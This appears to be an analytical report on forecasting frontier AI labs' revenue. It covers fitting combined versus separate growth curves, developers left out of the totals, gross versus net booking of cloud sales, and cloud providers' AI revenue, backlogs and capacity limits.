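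The choice of growth rate makes a large difference to the forecast. If combined revenue grows 4.7x a year from $131 billion, it reaches $1 trillion in early 2028 and $100 trillion in early 2031. At 2.4x a year, it reaches those levels in early 2029 and the spring of 2034. Three months is a short record, but a forecaster who uses 4.7x now has to explain why growth should speed up again.

### Fitting the sum or summing the fits

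A forecaster who wants a combined forecast can add up the labs' revenue and extend the total, or extend each lab's curve separately and add up the results. The two methods give very different answers.

In Epoch AI's separate fits from early 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 10x a year and OpenAI's grew 3.4x. The table starts from the two companies' revenue at the end of 2025 and compares the sum of those curves with a single curve that grows 4.7x a year. Revenue is in billions of dollars a year.

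| End of | Anthropic at 10x | OpenAI at 3.4x | Sum of the separate curves | Anthropic's share | Single combined curve at 4.7x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9 | 21 | 30 | 30% | 30 |
| 2026 | 90 | 71 | 161 | 56% | 141 |
| 2027 | 900 | 243 | 1,143 | 79% | 663 |
| 2028 | 9,000 | 825 | 9,825 | 92% | 3,115 |

By the end of 2028 the separate curves total $9.8 trillion, about three times the $3.1 trillion of the combined curve. Their total reaches $1 trillion four months earlier than the combined curve, $10 trillion nine months earlier and $100 trillion fourteen months earlier.

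The cause is a general property of exponential growth. Let Anthropic's growth factor be a, OpenAI's b, and Anthropic's share of the total s. At any moment the total is growing at a logarithmic rate of

s × ln(a) + (1 − s) × ln(b)

which is an average of the two labs' rates, weighted by their shares. At the end of 2025 this was 0.3 × ln(10) + 0.7 × ln(3.4), or 1.55, which corresponds to a growth factor of 4.7. So the two methods start from the same revenue and the same growth rate, and a forecaster looking only at current data could not choose between them.

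Anthropic's share of the total, s, rises from 30% because the ratio of its revenue to OpenAI's is multiplied by a/b, or 2.9, every year. The total therefore grows 5.4x in 2026, 7.1x in 2027 and 8.6x in 2028, and its annual growth approaches 10x as OpenAI's share approaches zero. The growth rate of a sum of exponentials with different growth rates always rises, so a forecaster who sums the fits assumes acceleration whether or not the data show it.

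The method is still worth taking seriously because it would have worked well recently. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster had extended each lab's growth over the previous year, 10x for Anthropic and 2.75x for OpenAI. The separate curves would have totaled about $103 billion at the end of October 2026, while a single curve at the combined growth rate of 3.1x would have given about $52 billion. The actual figure was $131 billion, so the single curve was too low by more than half, and the separate curves by about a fifth. The separate curves also implied a 66% share for Anthropic, close to the actual 62%.

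The separate fits did well because Anthropic was selling something new. At the start of 2024 it had only about 5% of combined revenue, so even tenfold growth barely changed the total. Summing separate fits makes sense when a small part of the market is growing fast by finding new customers and a forecast based on the total would miss that growth. It would also make sense for two products that do not compete, or for sales in two countries.

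Extrapolating each company's revenue separately makes much less sense when the fast-growing company is taking business from the slow one, and it stops making sense once the fast one is most of the market. In the table, Anthropic's revenue rises by $8.1 trillion during 2028, but OpenAI has at most $825 billion in revenue for Anthropic to take that year. Nearly all of the increase would have to be new spending on AI, so the forecast requires the whole market to grow almost tenfold in a year. Past gains in market share are not evidence that the market will grow that fast.

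By late 2026 the separate fits had also stopped agreeing with the combined data. With Anthropic at 62% of revenue, the fitted rates of 10x and 3.4x a year imply that total revenue should be growing at 6.6x a year, but since July it has grown at 2.4x a year. Summing the fits today would require new rates for both labs. Because the labs have recently grown at about the same pace, the sum would then give nearly the same forecast as extrapolating their combined revenue.

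A forecaster who needs a date for a particular lab can extend combined revenue and then multiply by a separate guess about the lab's share, which cannot exceed 100%. This helps check steep single-company curves. Larsen's curve for Anthropic reaches $10 trillion at the end of 2028, and even if Anthropic took the whole market, combined revenue would have to grow 6.9x a year for three years to match it.

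### Developers missing from the sum

OpenAI plus Anthropic is a convenient definition of the frontier developers, but it leaves out Google, among others. Leaving companies out lowers the starting level, though usually not by much. If the missing companies earn a fraction x of what the included ones do, and revenue grows by a factor of g each year, the omission delays the forecast by ln(1 + x)/ln(g) years. It distorts the growth rate only if the missing companies are growing faster or slower than the included ones.

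Other startups matter little on either count. The Information counted 34 AI startups with combined revenue of close to $80 billion a year in mid-2026, and The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had 89% of it. If revenue grows 4.7x a year, leaving out the other 32 delays the forecast by about four weeks. The whole group's revenue had grown 112% in six months, or 4.5x a year, which is close to the two labs' pace in 2025. Some of the smaller companies sell applications that may run on the two labs' models, so including them could count some revenue twice.

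The more companies a forecaster includes, the smaller each lab's market share is and the more room it has to grow. Anthropic earned about half of the $80 billion, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*, but about 56% of what it and OpenAI earned together. Adding the two labs' revenue together removes only the effect of competition between them, because they can also gain share from other companies.

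**Google DeepMind** is the most important omission, and its revenue is hard to find. The company reported £1.5 billion for 2023, but this was payment from other parts of Google's parent group for research, which says nothing about sales to customers. Epoch AI therefore estimated customer revenue for 2023 and 2024 from usage data:

1. For subscriptions, it compared Google's Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude on monthly users of the mobile apps, app downloads and visits to the chatbot websites. It assumed that Google earned about as much per user, download or visit as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and took the geometric mean of the resulting estimates.
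2. For the API, the service through which software developers pay to use a model, it did the same with visits to the pages that explain how to use it.
3. It added the two to get revenue at the end of 2024, then worked backward using the growth of each usage measure. It set subscription revenue to zero before April 2024, since Gemini's first paid plan began that February with two free months.
4. It repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs. Revenue per unit of usage could be up to five times higher or lower than at the other labs, and the growth rate up to 20% higher or lower (both as 90% intervals).

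The uncertainty is large. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic differed from other public estimates by at most 15%, but its estimates for Google DeepMind differed by 48% to 85%, possibly because the other estimates included different kinds of revenue. Visits to documentation are also a biased measure. Many developers have copied the format of OpenAI's API for their own models, so some visitors to OpenAI's pages are probably not its customers.

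Even a fivefold error in Google's AI revenue is tolerable when estimating the level of the labs' combined revenue. If Google earned 20% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, leaving it out would make the forecast date about six weeks later, assuming 4.7x annual growth. If Google earned as much as the two combined, the delay would be a little over five months.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. Epoch's method assumes that revenue per visit or user stays constant, so its revenue estimates grow only as fast as visits or users do. Much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers spending far more. A company whose coding agents do nine times as much work does not visit the documentation nine times as often, so a method like this would have badly underestimated Anthropic's growth in 2026. It could be underestimating Google's growth too.

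Epoch's estimate also leaves out the value of AI inside Google's own products, such as the AI-written summaries in its search results. Epoch thought this might be much larger than what DeepMind's models earn from outside customers. There is no obvious way to include it, because nobody pays for the summaries separately. Meta presents the same problem. When Epoch looked at it in early 2025, Meta gave its Llama models away, offered a free chatbot and sold no API access. Its AI revenue was therefore close to zero, although its AI may have been worth a great deal to its advertising business. If more AI ends up inside products that customers already pay for, the combined series will grow more slowly than AI use.

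**xAI** has the opposite problem, because the AI revenue reported by its parent company, SpaceX, is too broad. That revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). If it were all xAI's, xAI would be earning at a rate of $30 billion a year after growing more than ninefold, which would make it look similar to Anthropic. But Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the revenue to leasing out computing power, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, reported deals with Anthropic and Google, and xAI's Grok models. You and Bye put xAI's own revenue at under $1 billion a year before SpaceX acquired it.

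Adding SpaceX's AI revenue to the combined series would therefore be a mistake. If Anthropic is paying SpaceX for computing power, that money is already in Anthropic's revenue, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor moved existing sales to a new owner. Combined revenue grew about 5.8x between August 2025 and August 2026, and including SpaceX would raise that to 6.4x. The faster growth and higher starting level would together bring the date for $100 trillion forward by nearly four months. Leaving xAI out is a much smaller error than including the whole SpaceX figure.

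### Chinese developers

Chinese labs are easier to add. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho found that six leading Chinese firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* puts annual revenue at about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover selling access to models, so their total AI revenue is higher. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group reached almost the same total, $10.7 billion, for these six and the video company Kuaishou.

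At 4.7x growth a year, leaving out 10% of revenue delays the forecast by a little over three weeks. Zhipu grew from $74 million a year in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, and MiniMax grew about fourfold over the same months, but Zhipu's increase added only about $1.5 billion to the industry's revenue while OpenAI and Anthropic added $75 billion. Extrapolating Zhipu's revenue separately and adding it to the total would be an extreme case of the mistake of summing separate fits, because at that pace Zhipu would overtake every other company within about a year.

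ByteDance, the largest of the six, gives a better idea of whether the group is catching up. In early 2025 Epoch put a loose upper limit of $220 million a year on ByteDance's AI revenue by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of text) its models processed by the list price. That revenue is now $4 billion, so it has grown at least 18-fold, compared with 16-fold for OpenAI and Anthropic combined over about the same period. The two ByteDance figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that including the company would not have changed the growth rate much.

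Adding the Chinese firms partway through the series would change the growth rate. This could happen by accident, because Epoch AI has no formal criteria for which companies go into its dataset and had left out Alibaba for lack of data. If a forecaster includes Chinese revenue at the end of a year but not at the beginning, measured growth rises from 4.7x to 5.2x. That makes a thousandfold rise appear to take about three months less, a larger error than leaving the Chinese firms out.

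Developer revenue also misses much of what customers spend on Chinese models. Most of these labs publish their models' weights, the files needed to run them, so other companies can sell access to the same model. Zhipu put its GLM 5.3 Flash model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in August 2026 and published the weights the same day. By mid-September, 26 competitors were offering it, eight of them at lower prices. 张 reports that Zhipu's share of the model's usage there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total usage rose 17%, while the amount Zhipu served fell 70%.

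张 cites an estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. If that applied to all of DeepSeek's $1 billion in revenue, customers would be spending over $12 billion a year on its models, more than the six Chinese firms earn together. Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting its Kimi K3 model. If it succeeds, its revenue will rise without customers spending any more on AI.

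## How labs book sales made through cloud providers

The combined series adds two revenue figures calculated under different accounting rules. In the August 2026 total from You and Bye, Anthropic's $65 billion includes everything customers paid for its models through cloud providers, but OpenAI's $40 billion excludes much of what customers paid for OpenAI's models that way.

When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a lab's model, the lab can book the sale gross or net. If it books gross, it records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. If it books net, it records only the share it keeps. Anthropic books these sales gross. OpenAI books certain partner sales net, and in early 2026 it counted $20 of every $100, according to Semafor. A $100 purchase of this kind therefore added five times as much to Anthropic's revenue as to OpenAI's. Both labs record direct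 sales, such as ChatGPT subscriptions, in full.

Both treatments comply with US accounting rules. Under the revenue standard, ASC 606, a company that controls a service before it reaches the customer is the principal and books revenue gross. A company that only arranges for another company to supply it is an agent and books revenue net. Signs of control include responsibility for delivering the service, freedom to set the price, and the risk of unsold stock. Uniqus' *Built on Borrowed Intelligence* points out that startups building applications on a lab's model face the same question. Their revenue is therefore no easier to compare.

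Anthropic argues that it is the principal in sales made through cloud providers because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider of the OpenAI models sold on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the regulator.

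### OpenAI's $50 billion and $70 billion

In autumn 2026, this difference briefly made OpenAI's revenue look much larger than it was under the company's own accounting. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion on OpenAI's own method. The $70 billion figure came from information for investors who wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's, so it included partner sales at their full value. Technology shares fell on the day of the second report, partly because investors worried about OpenAI's growth, according to 董, in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*.

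The higher figure is 1.4 times the lower one. If that ratio stays constant, switching from net to gross causes an error in the revenue level. If revenue triples each year, that error brings a forecast date forward by just under four months.

Switching methods partway through the series causes a much larger error. In mid-August, OpenAI had put its run rate at about $40 billion, using its own method. A forecaster who compared that with the $70 billion figure would calculate 75% growth in six weeks, or about 130x a year. Measured the same way both times, the run rate rose from $40 billion to $50 billion, which is 25% growth, or about 7x a year.

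Few people would extrapolate 130x, but the same mistake is harder to spot over a longer period. From the end of 2025 to the end of September, OpenAI's revenue grew at a rate of 3.2x a year if every figure uses OpenAI's own method, and 5.0x if the last figure is gross. At the first rate, OpenAI reaches $1 trillion in the spring of 2029. At the second, it gets there about eleven months earlier, and the error grows to two years for $100 trillion.

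The 70% growth in the September report probably didn't result from this mistake, though it looks as if it did. Growth of 70% to $70 billion implies a run rate of about $41 billion at the start of July. If that were a net figure, OpenAI's net run rate would have been between $41 billion and $50 billion all summer, and it would have booked more than $11 billion in the third quarter, but it booked $10 billion. If the $41 billion was gross, the net run rate rose from about $29 billion to $50 billion, which fits the booked revenue well.

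Confusingly, 董 reports that OpenAI also expected its run rate to reach about $70 billion by the end of 2026 on its own accounting method. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to that target would have put the run rate at about $63 billion at the end of November. It was still $50 billion, about 20% lower, which matches the reported shortfall. If OpenAI does announce $70 billion, the headline number will be the same as the other $70 billion figure, but it will represent 40% growth since September.

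### How much Anthropic sells through clouds

Anthropic's confidential prospectus, which Reuters obtained in September, shows that sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 11% of the company's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% ($2.16 billion) in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read* that the public filing of October 26 also books these sales gross.

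These numbers are enough to estimate a net series. If c is the share of revenue that comes through clouds and f is the provider's cut, then

net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − f × c)

The table applies this to the annual revenue from the public filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It also uses the 2025 cut of 16% for the two earlier years, which is an assumption.

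| Year | Gross revenue (millions of dollars) | Share through clouds | Net revenue (millions of dollars) | Gross growth | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 11% | 40 | | |
| 2024 | 386 | 32% | 366 | 9.4x | 9.1x |
| 2025 | 4,585 | 47% | 4,234 | 11.9x | 11.6x |

Gross revenue grew faster because an increasing share of it went to the clouds. When the cloud share rises from c₀ to c₁, gross growth exceeds net growth by a factor of

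(1 − f × c₀) / (1 − f × c₁)

For Anthropic this comes to a factor of 1.06 over two years, or about 3% a year. At Anthropic's growth rate, that shortens the time to a thousandfold rise by only two weeks. Even if Anthropic sold everything through clouds at the same 16% cut, its gross revenue would rise only another 10% or so relative to its net revenue, equal to about a month of growth at 3x a year.

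A rising cloud share would matter much more if the provider took a larger cut. If the provider kept 80%, as Microsoft did when OpenAI counted $20 of every $100, the same rise from 11% to 47% would make gross revenue's annual growth multiple 21% higher than net revenue's. If a lab's net revenue tripled every year, its gross revenue would grow 3.6x a year, and a thousandfold rise would take 5.4 years in gross revenue instead of 6.3 in net revenue.

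Anthropic's cloud share may have kept rising after 2025. At the end of that year, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the money that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier. The 60% is higher than their 47% share of annual revenue, which could mean that cloud sales were growing faster than other sales or that payments through the clouds arrive more slowly. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its 2026 revenue by 6–10%. If the cloud providers take a 16% cut of the sales they handle, this implies a cloud share between 37% and 62%.

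Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. This was true, since 6–10% of $65 billion is about $4–6.5 billion. But it accounts for only a small part of Anthropic's $25 billion lead over OpenAI in the summer.

### OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft

Until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft each paid the other a share of revenue. Microsoft paid OpenAI $20 of every $100 it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, and OpenAI recorded only that $20. OpenAI also paid Microsoft 20% of its own revenue. The Decoder reports that OpenAI states its revenue before deducting that payment. At a run rate of $50 billion, about $10 billion a year therefore goes to Microsoft but still counts as OpenAI's revenue.

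Microsoft and OpenAI changed their deal on April 27. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue (OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*), and in return OpenAI became free to sell through other clouds (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% through 2030, but the total is now capped (Quartz, 2026). Particle News reports that the cap is $38 billion.

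The new terms create a small break in OpenAI's net revenue series. Semafor reported that gross booking would have added up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate in the spring. If the full $8 billion was the 80% Microsoft kept, customers were spending about $10 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Azure, and OpenAI was recording $2 billion of it, about 8% of its revenue at the time. The new deal removes that $2 billion from OpenAI's revenue, even though customers may be spending as much as before. If revenue grows 3x a year, the loss delays a forecast by about four weeks.

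OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are a cost, like rent or wages, and customers paid the full amount for OpenAI's products, so there is good reason not to deduct the payments from revenue. Deducting them would also make the series jump by 25% once the payments reached their cap. The cap is $38 billion, which at a 20% rate corresponds to $190 billion of revenue. 董 reports that OpenAI expects to book about $35 billion in 2026. If the count began in January 2026 and revenue tripled every year, OpenAI would reach the cap in early 2028.

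Microsoft does not publish how large the revenue-share payments are. *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* (杨) reports that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That total also includes OpenAI's spending on computing power. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the September quarter. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, so a 20% share would be about $2 billion, with the other $8 billion presumably paying for computing.

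### Putting both labs on one basis

To get a gross total, a forecaster can leave Anthropic's revenue as reported and multiply OpenAI's by 1.4. To get a net total, the forecaster can leave OpenAI's revenue as reported and reduce Anthropic's by 8%. Neither method subtracts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The factor of 1.4 applies to autumn 2026. For the spring, Semafor's figure gives a factor of at most 1.3, because it adds no more than $8 billion to a run rate of about $25 billion.

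The two adjustments differ so much in size because the labs have different deals with cloud providers. Anthropic keeps about $84 of a $100 cloud sale, so booking the sale net makes little difference. OpenAI kept $20 under the old terms and may now receive nothing from sales on Azure. OpenAI therefore never receives at least some of the extra $20 billion in its gross figure.

The table applies the rule to the labs' run rates at the end of March and October 2026. It uses $50 billion for OpenAI in October, since its run rate was about the same in September and November. Revenue is in billions of dollars a year, and the dates assume growth continues at the rate in the same row.

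| Basis | End of March | End of October | Growth per year | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both net | 53 | 125 | 4.4x | March 2028 | May 2031 |
| As reported | 55 | 131 | 4.4x | March 2028 | April 2031 |
| Both gross | 63 | 151 | 4.5x | February 2028 | March 2031 |
| As reported in March, gross in October | 55 | 151 | 5.6x | December 2027 | August 2030 |

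These dates are probably all too early, because the labs have grown much more slowly since July, but the comparison between them still holds. The gross total is $26 billion larger than the net total, yet the dates differ by only about two months. The series as reported mixes gross and net, but it gives almost the same date because it mixes them in the same way at both data points. Changing the method partway through, however, makes the $100 trillion date about eight months earlier than the series as reported does.

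The conversion is less precise than the table makes it look. 董 writes that investors tried to restate the two labs' figures and decided there was too little public information to do it accurately. The split of OpenAI's $20 billion between Azure and other partners is unknown, and the 8% for Anthropic is from 2025. But at 3x growth, a $5 billion error in the October gross total would move the date by less than two weeks.

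The choice of basis matters more when comparing the labs. With both on a net basis, Anthropic had about 60% of the October total, close to the 62% in the reported figures. With both on a gross basis, it had 54%, and its lead over OpenAI was $11 billion instead of the reported $31 billion. OpenAI's gross revenue may have been as high as $33 billion at the end of March, in which case Anthropic took the lead a few weeks later than the reported figures show.

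Gross revenue better measures what customers will pay for a lab's models, which is what most revenue thresholds are about. It also doesn't fall when a lab renegotiates its contract with a cloud provider. But OpenAI's gross revenue is public for only two dates, and both figures come from unnamed sources. For now, it is safer to measure growth from the figures each lab reports using its own method, and to use the gross total only as the starting level. At 3x annual growth, starting from the gross total of $151 billion instead of $131 billion makes every forecast date about seven weeks earlier.

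## Extrapolating cloud providers' AI revenue

Forecasters who distrust the labs' bookkeeping can look instead at the companies that run the data centers. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Oracle publish results every quarter and sell computing power to many AI developers. But what they call AI revenue combines four businesses, and they often report it together with ordinary cloud sales.

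Cloud providers earn AI revenue by renting processors to AI labs, which use them to train models and serve customers. They also rent processors to others, including companies that run their own models or open-weight ones. They resell the labs' models through services such as Microsoft's Foundry and Amazon's Bedrock, and they sell their own AI products, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

The table shows how four $100 payments would appear in lab revenue and in cloud AI revenue. The $60 rent figure is invented.

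| Payment of $100 | Lab revenue | Cloud AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer subscribes to ChatGPT, and OpenAI spends $60 of the money on rented processors | $100 | $60 |
| A bank rents processors to run an open-weight model | $0 | $100 |
| A company buys Copilot subscriptions from Microsoft | Depends on the model | $100 |
| A lab spends investors' money on a training run | $0 | $100 |

The bank's payment is the best reason to use the cloud series. If DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, lab revenue misses most of that spending, some of which goes to cloud providers. Copilot is a similar case because Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology without paying for it, though Copilot also runs on Anthropic's models. When a cloud provider resells a model, its revenue depends on whether it books the full sale (gross) or only its own share (net).

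Money that customers pay a lab directly, such as for a ChatGPT subscription, appears in cloud providers' AI revenue only if the lab spends it on renting compute. Training runs are a bigger problem for forecasters, because the rent a lab pays for them counts as cloud revenue even if no customer has bought anything from the lab yet.

### The disclosed figures

The clearest AI figure comes from Microsoft (2026), which told investors in April that its AI business had passed $37 billion a year, up 123%. That implies about $16.6 billion a year earlier. Chief executive Satya Nadella and finance chief Amy Hood both gave the number in their prepared remarks without saying what it includes. Microsoft's figure grew 2.23x over those twelve months, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew more than fivefold, based on an interpolation between You and Bye's figures.

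At 2.23x a year, Microsoft's AI revenue would reach $1 trillion in the spring of 2030 and $100 trillion in early 2036. Those dates are about two and five years later, respectively, than the dates for the two labs at their recent pace of 4.4x. But the 2.23x rate is one company's growth over one year, so it has the same problem as a single lab's curve. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at an Oracle site, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. When OpenAI gives Oracle work that it might have given Microsoft, Microsoft's AI revenue grows more slowly even though total spending is the same.

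The companies have also published growth figures for parts of their AI business. Revenue from Microsoft's AI hiring products on LinkedIn passed $450 million a year in April, and revenue from Foundry more than doubled in the year to June. Spending on Bedrock by Fortune 500 companies rose almost sevenfold in a year, Wallstreetcn reports, while the amount of text Bedrock processed rose almost 17-fold. Google customers who were using Gemini Enterprise in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later. Demand seems to be growing fast, but these figures cover selected products or customers, and most don't include a dollar amount to extrapolate from.

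The largest published figures are for total cloud sales. In the table, the Azure figure comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), the Amazon Web Services (AWS) figure from D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), the Google figure from Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026), and the Oracle figure from 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报* (2026).

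| Business | Quarter ending | Revenue (billions of dollars) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | September 2026 | 46.0 | 1.39x |
| Microsoft Azure | September 2026 | 33.2 | 1.48x |
| Google Cloud | September 2026 | 30.7 | 2.03x |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | August 2026 | 7.4 | 2.21x |
| Total | | 117.3 | 1.59x |

None of these figures measures AI revenue alone, and a forecaster can't calculate AI revenue by assuming that all growth above some normal rate comes from AI. Microsoft said that new capacity had increased sales of both AI and non-AI services. AI and non-AI revenue are also getting harder to separate. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that customers who build AI agents also buy ordinary computing, storage and databases for the agents to use.

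Total cloud revenue is about $469 billion a year. If it keeps growing 1.59x a year, it will reach $1 trillion in the spring of 2028, about when the labs' combined revenue would, but it won't reach $100 trillion until 2038. The first date is early only because the series starts with a large amount of ordinary cloud business, which isn't evidence of very capable AI.

Combining AI and non-AI sales can also make growth appear to speed up, as summing the labs' separate curves can. Suppose AI is 20% of a provider's sales and grows 2.2x a year, while the other 80% grows 1.2x. Total sales grow 1.40x in the first year and 1.51x in the second, although neither part has sped up. Azure's growth rose from 40% to 43% to 48% over three quarters of 2026, and some of that increase may have come from a change in the mix.

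### How much comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in annual cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies. That fits the $24.1 billion it reportedly booked from OpenAI in the same year, which is 11% of the total. But the $214 billion includes a lot of ordinary business, such as office software.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is much higher. If that revenue grew steadily at 2.23x a year, it was between $31 billion and $34 billion in the year to June, depending on whether the $37 billion run rate is for the end of the March quarter or the whole quarter. OpenAI's $24.1 billion would be between 70% and 80% of that. The true share could be lower, since Microsoft may not count everything OpenAI buys as AI.

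OpenAI has since become more important to Microsoft. It paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, a figure that dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) also reports. This was 16% of Microsoft's cloud revenue that quarter, and amounts to $40 billion at an annual rate, more than Microsoft's entire AI business was earning in the spring.

Contracts for future work are even more concentrated. A company's backlog, or remaining performance obligations, is revenue that customers have committed to but the company has not yet booked. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $678 billion in July, up 84% in a year, but up only 25% excluding OpenAI.

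Those growth rates imply a minimum for OpenAI's share. The backlog a year earlier was $678 billion divided by 1.84, or about $368 billion. If none of that was OpenAI's, the non-OpenAI backlog grew 25% to $461 billion, which leaves $217 billion for OpenAI, or 32% of the total. If the earlier backlog included some OpenAI contracts, OpenAI's share is now larger. The same calculation for April gives at least $230 billion, or 37%.

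OpenAI had therefore promised to pay Microsoft more than four times OpenAI's current annual revenue of about $50 billion. It can probably keep that promise only if its sales grow a great deal or investors keep funding it. A forecaster who treats the backlog as evidence of future AI revenue is partly relying on OpenAI's own growth forecast.

The backlog is more useful for predicting revenue over the next year. Microsoft expected to recognize about 30% of its backlog, or roughly $203 billion, as revenue within twelve months. That part had grown 37% in a year, less than half as fast as the whole backlog. Oracle expects to recognize about half of its $664 billion backlog within three years. Oracle's newest AI contracts, worth more than $30 billion, will bring in no revenue before its 2028 fiscal year.

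Oracle is building data centers for OpenAI and other customers, so part of its backlog is OpenAI's. Amazon's backlog of $578 billion has at least doubled in a year. Both backlogs combine all customers, without separating out OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's distribution payments to Amazon and Google can't be used to estimate its spending on computing either, because they are commissions on sales, not rent for processors.

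### Whose money pays the rent

On Microsoft's April call, the analyst Keith Weiss asked who was paying for all this, given that companies' technology budgets were not expected to rise. Nadella replied that the money would come from customers whose costs fell or revenue rose because of AI agents. Skeptics say most of it is venture capital that the labs pass on to the cloud providers.

This is largely true of OpenAI. Its quarterly results and run rates suggest that it took in a little over $20 billion in revenue in the year to June 2026, less than the $24.1 billion Microsoft booked from it. Investors and lenders would have had to cover about 15% of its Microsoft bill even if it had no other costs, and it also had to pay its staff and other suppliers.

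The gap has been closing, though, and in the September quarter OpenAI's revenue roughly matched its payments to Microsoft. From the middle of the earlier year to the middle of that quarter, its revenue grew about 2.9x a year and its payments to Microsoft about 2.2x a year. Some of the difference may be due to OpenAI moving work to Oracle and other providers.

Anthropic is a strong counterexample. Its adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, so its customers' payments covered all its operating costs, including computing, except the charges that this measure excludes. The skeptics are therefore largely right about Microsoft's AI revenue, most of which seems to depend on OpenAI, but not about the rent that Anthropic pays.

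The investors' contribution distorts the forecast date mainly when it grows or shrinks relative to what customers pay. If labs always spent 1.2 times their revenue on rent, the cloud series would be too high but would still grow at the right rate. If rent instead falls from 1.2 to 1.0 times revenue in a year when lab revenue triples, cloud revenue from the labs grows only 2.5x, and a forecaster who extrapolates it will expect transformative AI too late. If the labs' spending rose faster than their revenue, the forecast would be too early.

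Cloud revenue can also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI's usefulness. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, it would have to cut its spending on processors quickly, even if it kept all its customers.

### Capacity limits and changing definitions

Cloud providers say they could sell more computing power than they have. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that capacity would fall short of demand in 2026 and probably in 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). Oracle's AI processors were in use 97.9% of the time in the quarter to August. When customers' contracts ran out, Oracle renewed or resold the capacity at prices 20% higher, although most of the processors were at least four years old.

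When nearly every processor is busy, revenue can grow only as fast as capacity and prices do. Microsoft plans to double its capacity in two years, or about 41% growth a year. Azure's revenue also grew 41% in the year to June 2026. The match is partly a coincidence, because Microsoft also got more out of its existing machines, but limited capacity explains why Azure's revenue hasn't grown as fast as an AI lab's.

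Microsoft's AI revenue has grown faster than its total capacity, presumably because AI uses a larger share of the machines or earns more per machine. Once AI uses most of the machines, its share can't grow much further, and revenue growth has to come from new data centers, higher prices and better efficiency.

New capacity also arrives in large blocks. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts to AI customers in one quarter, almost three times the previous quarter's amount and 73% of the amount for the whole previous fiscal year. A growth rate measured over one or two quarters may therefore depend mostly on when a few buildings opened.

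Microsoft has also changed which figures it reports. It used to report how many percentage points AI added to Azure's growth, but had stopped by October 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). A year later, it published Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release also introduced a division called Agents and Infra, with quarterly revenue of $76.8 billion. Despite the division's name, this revenue isn't all from AI, because it includes Microsoft 365 office software, and it grew only 25%.

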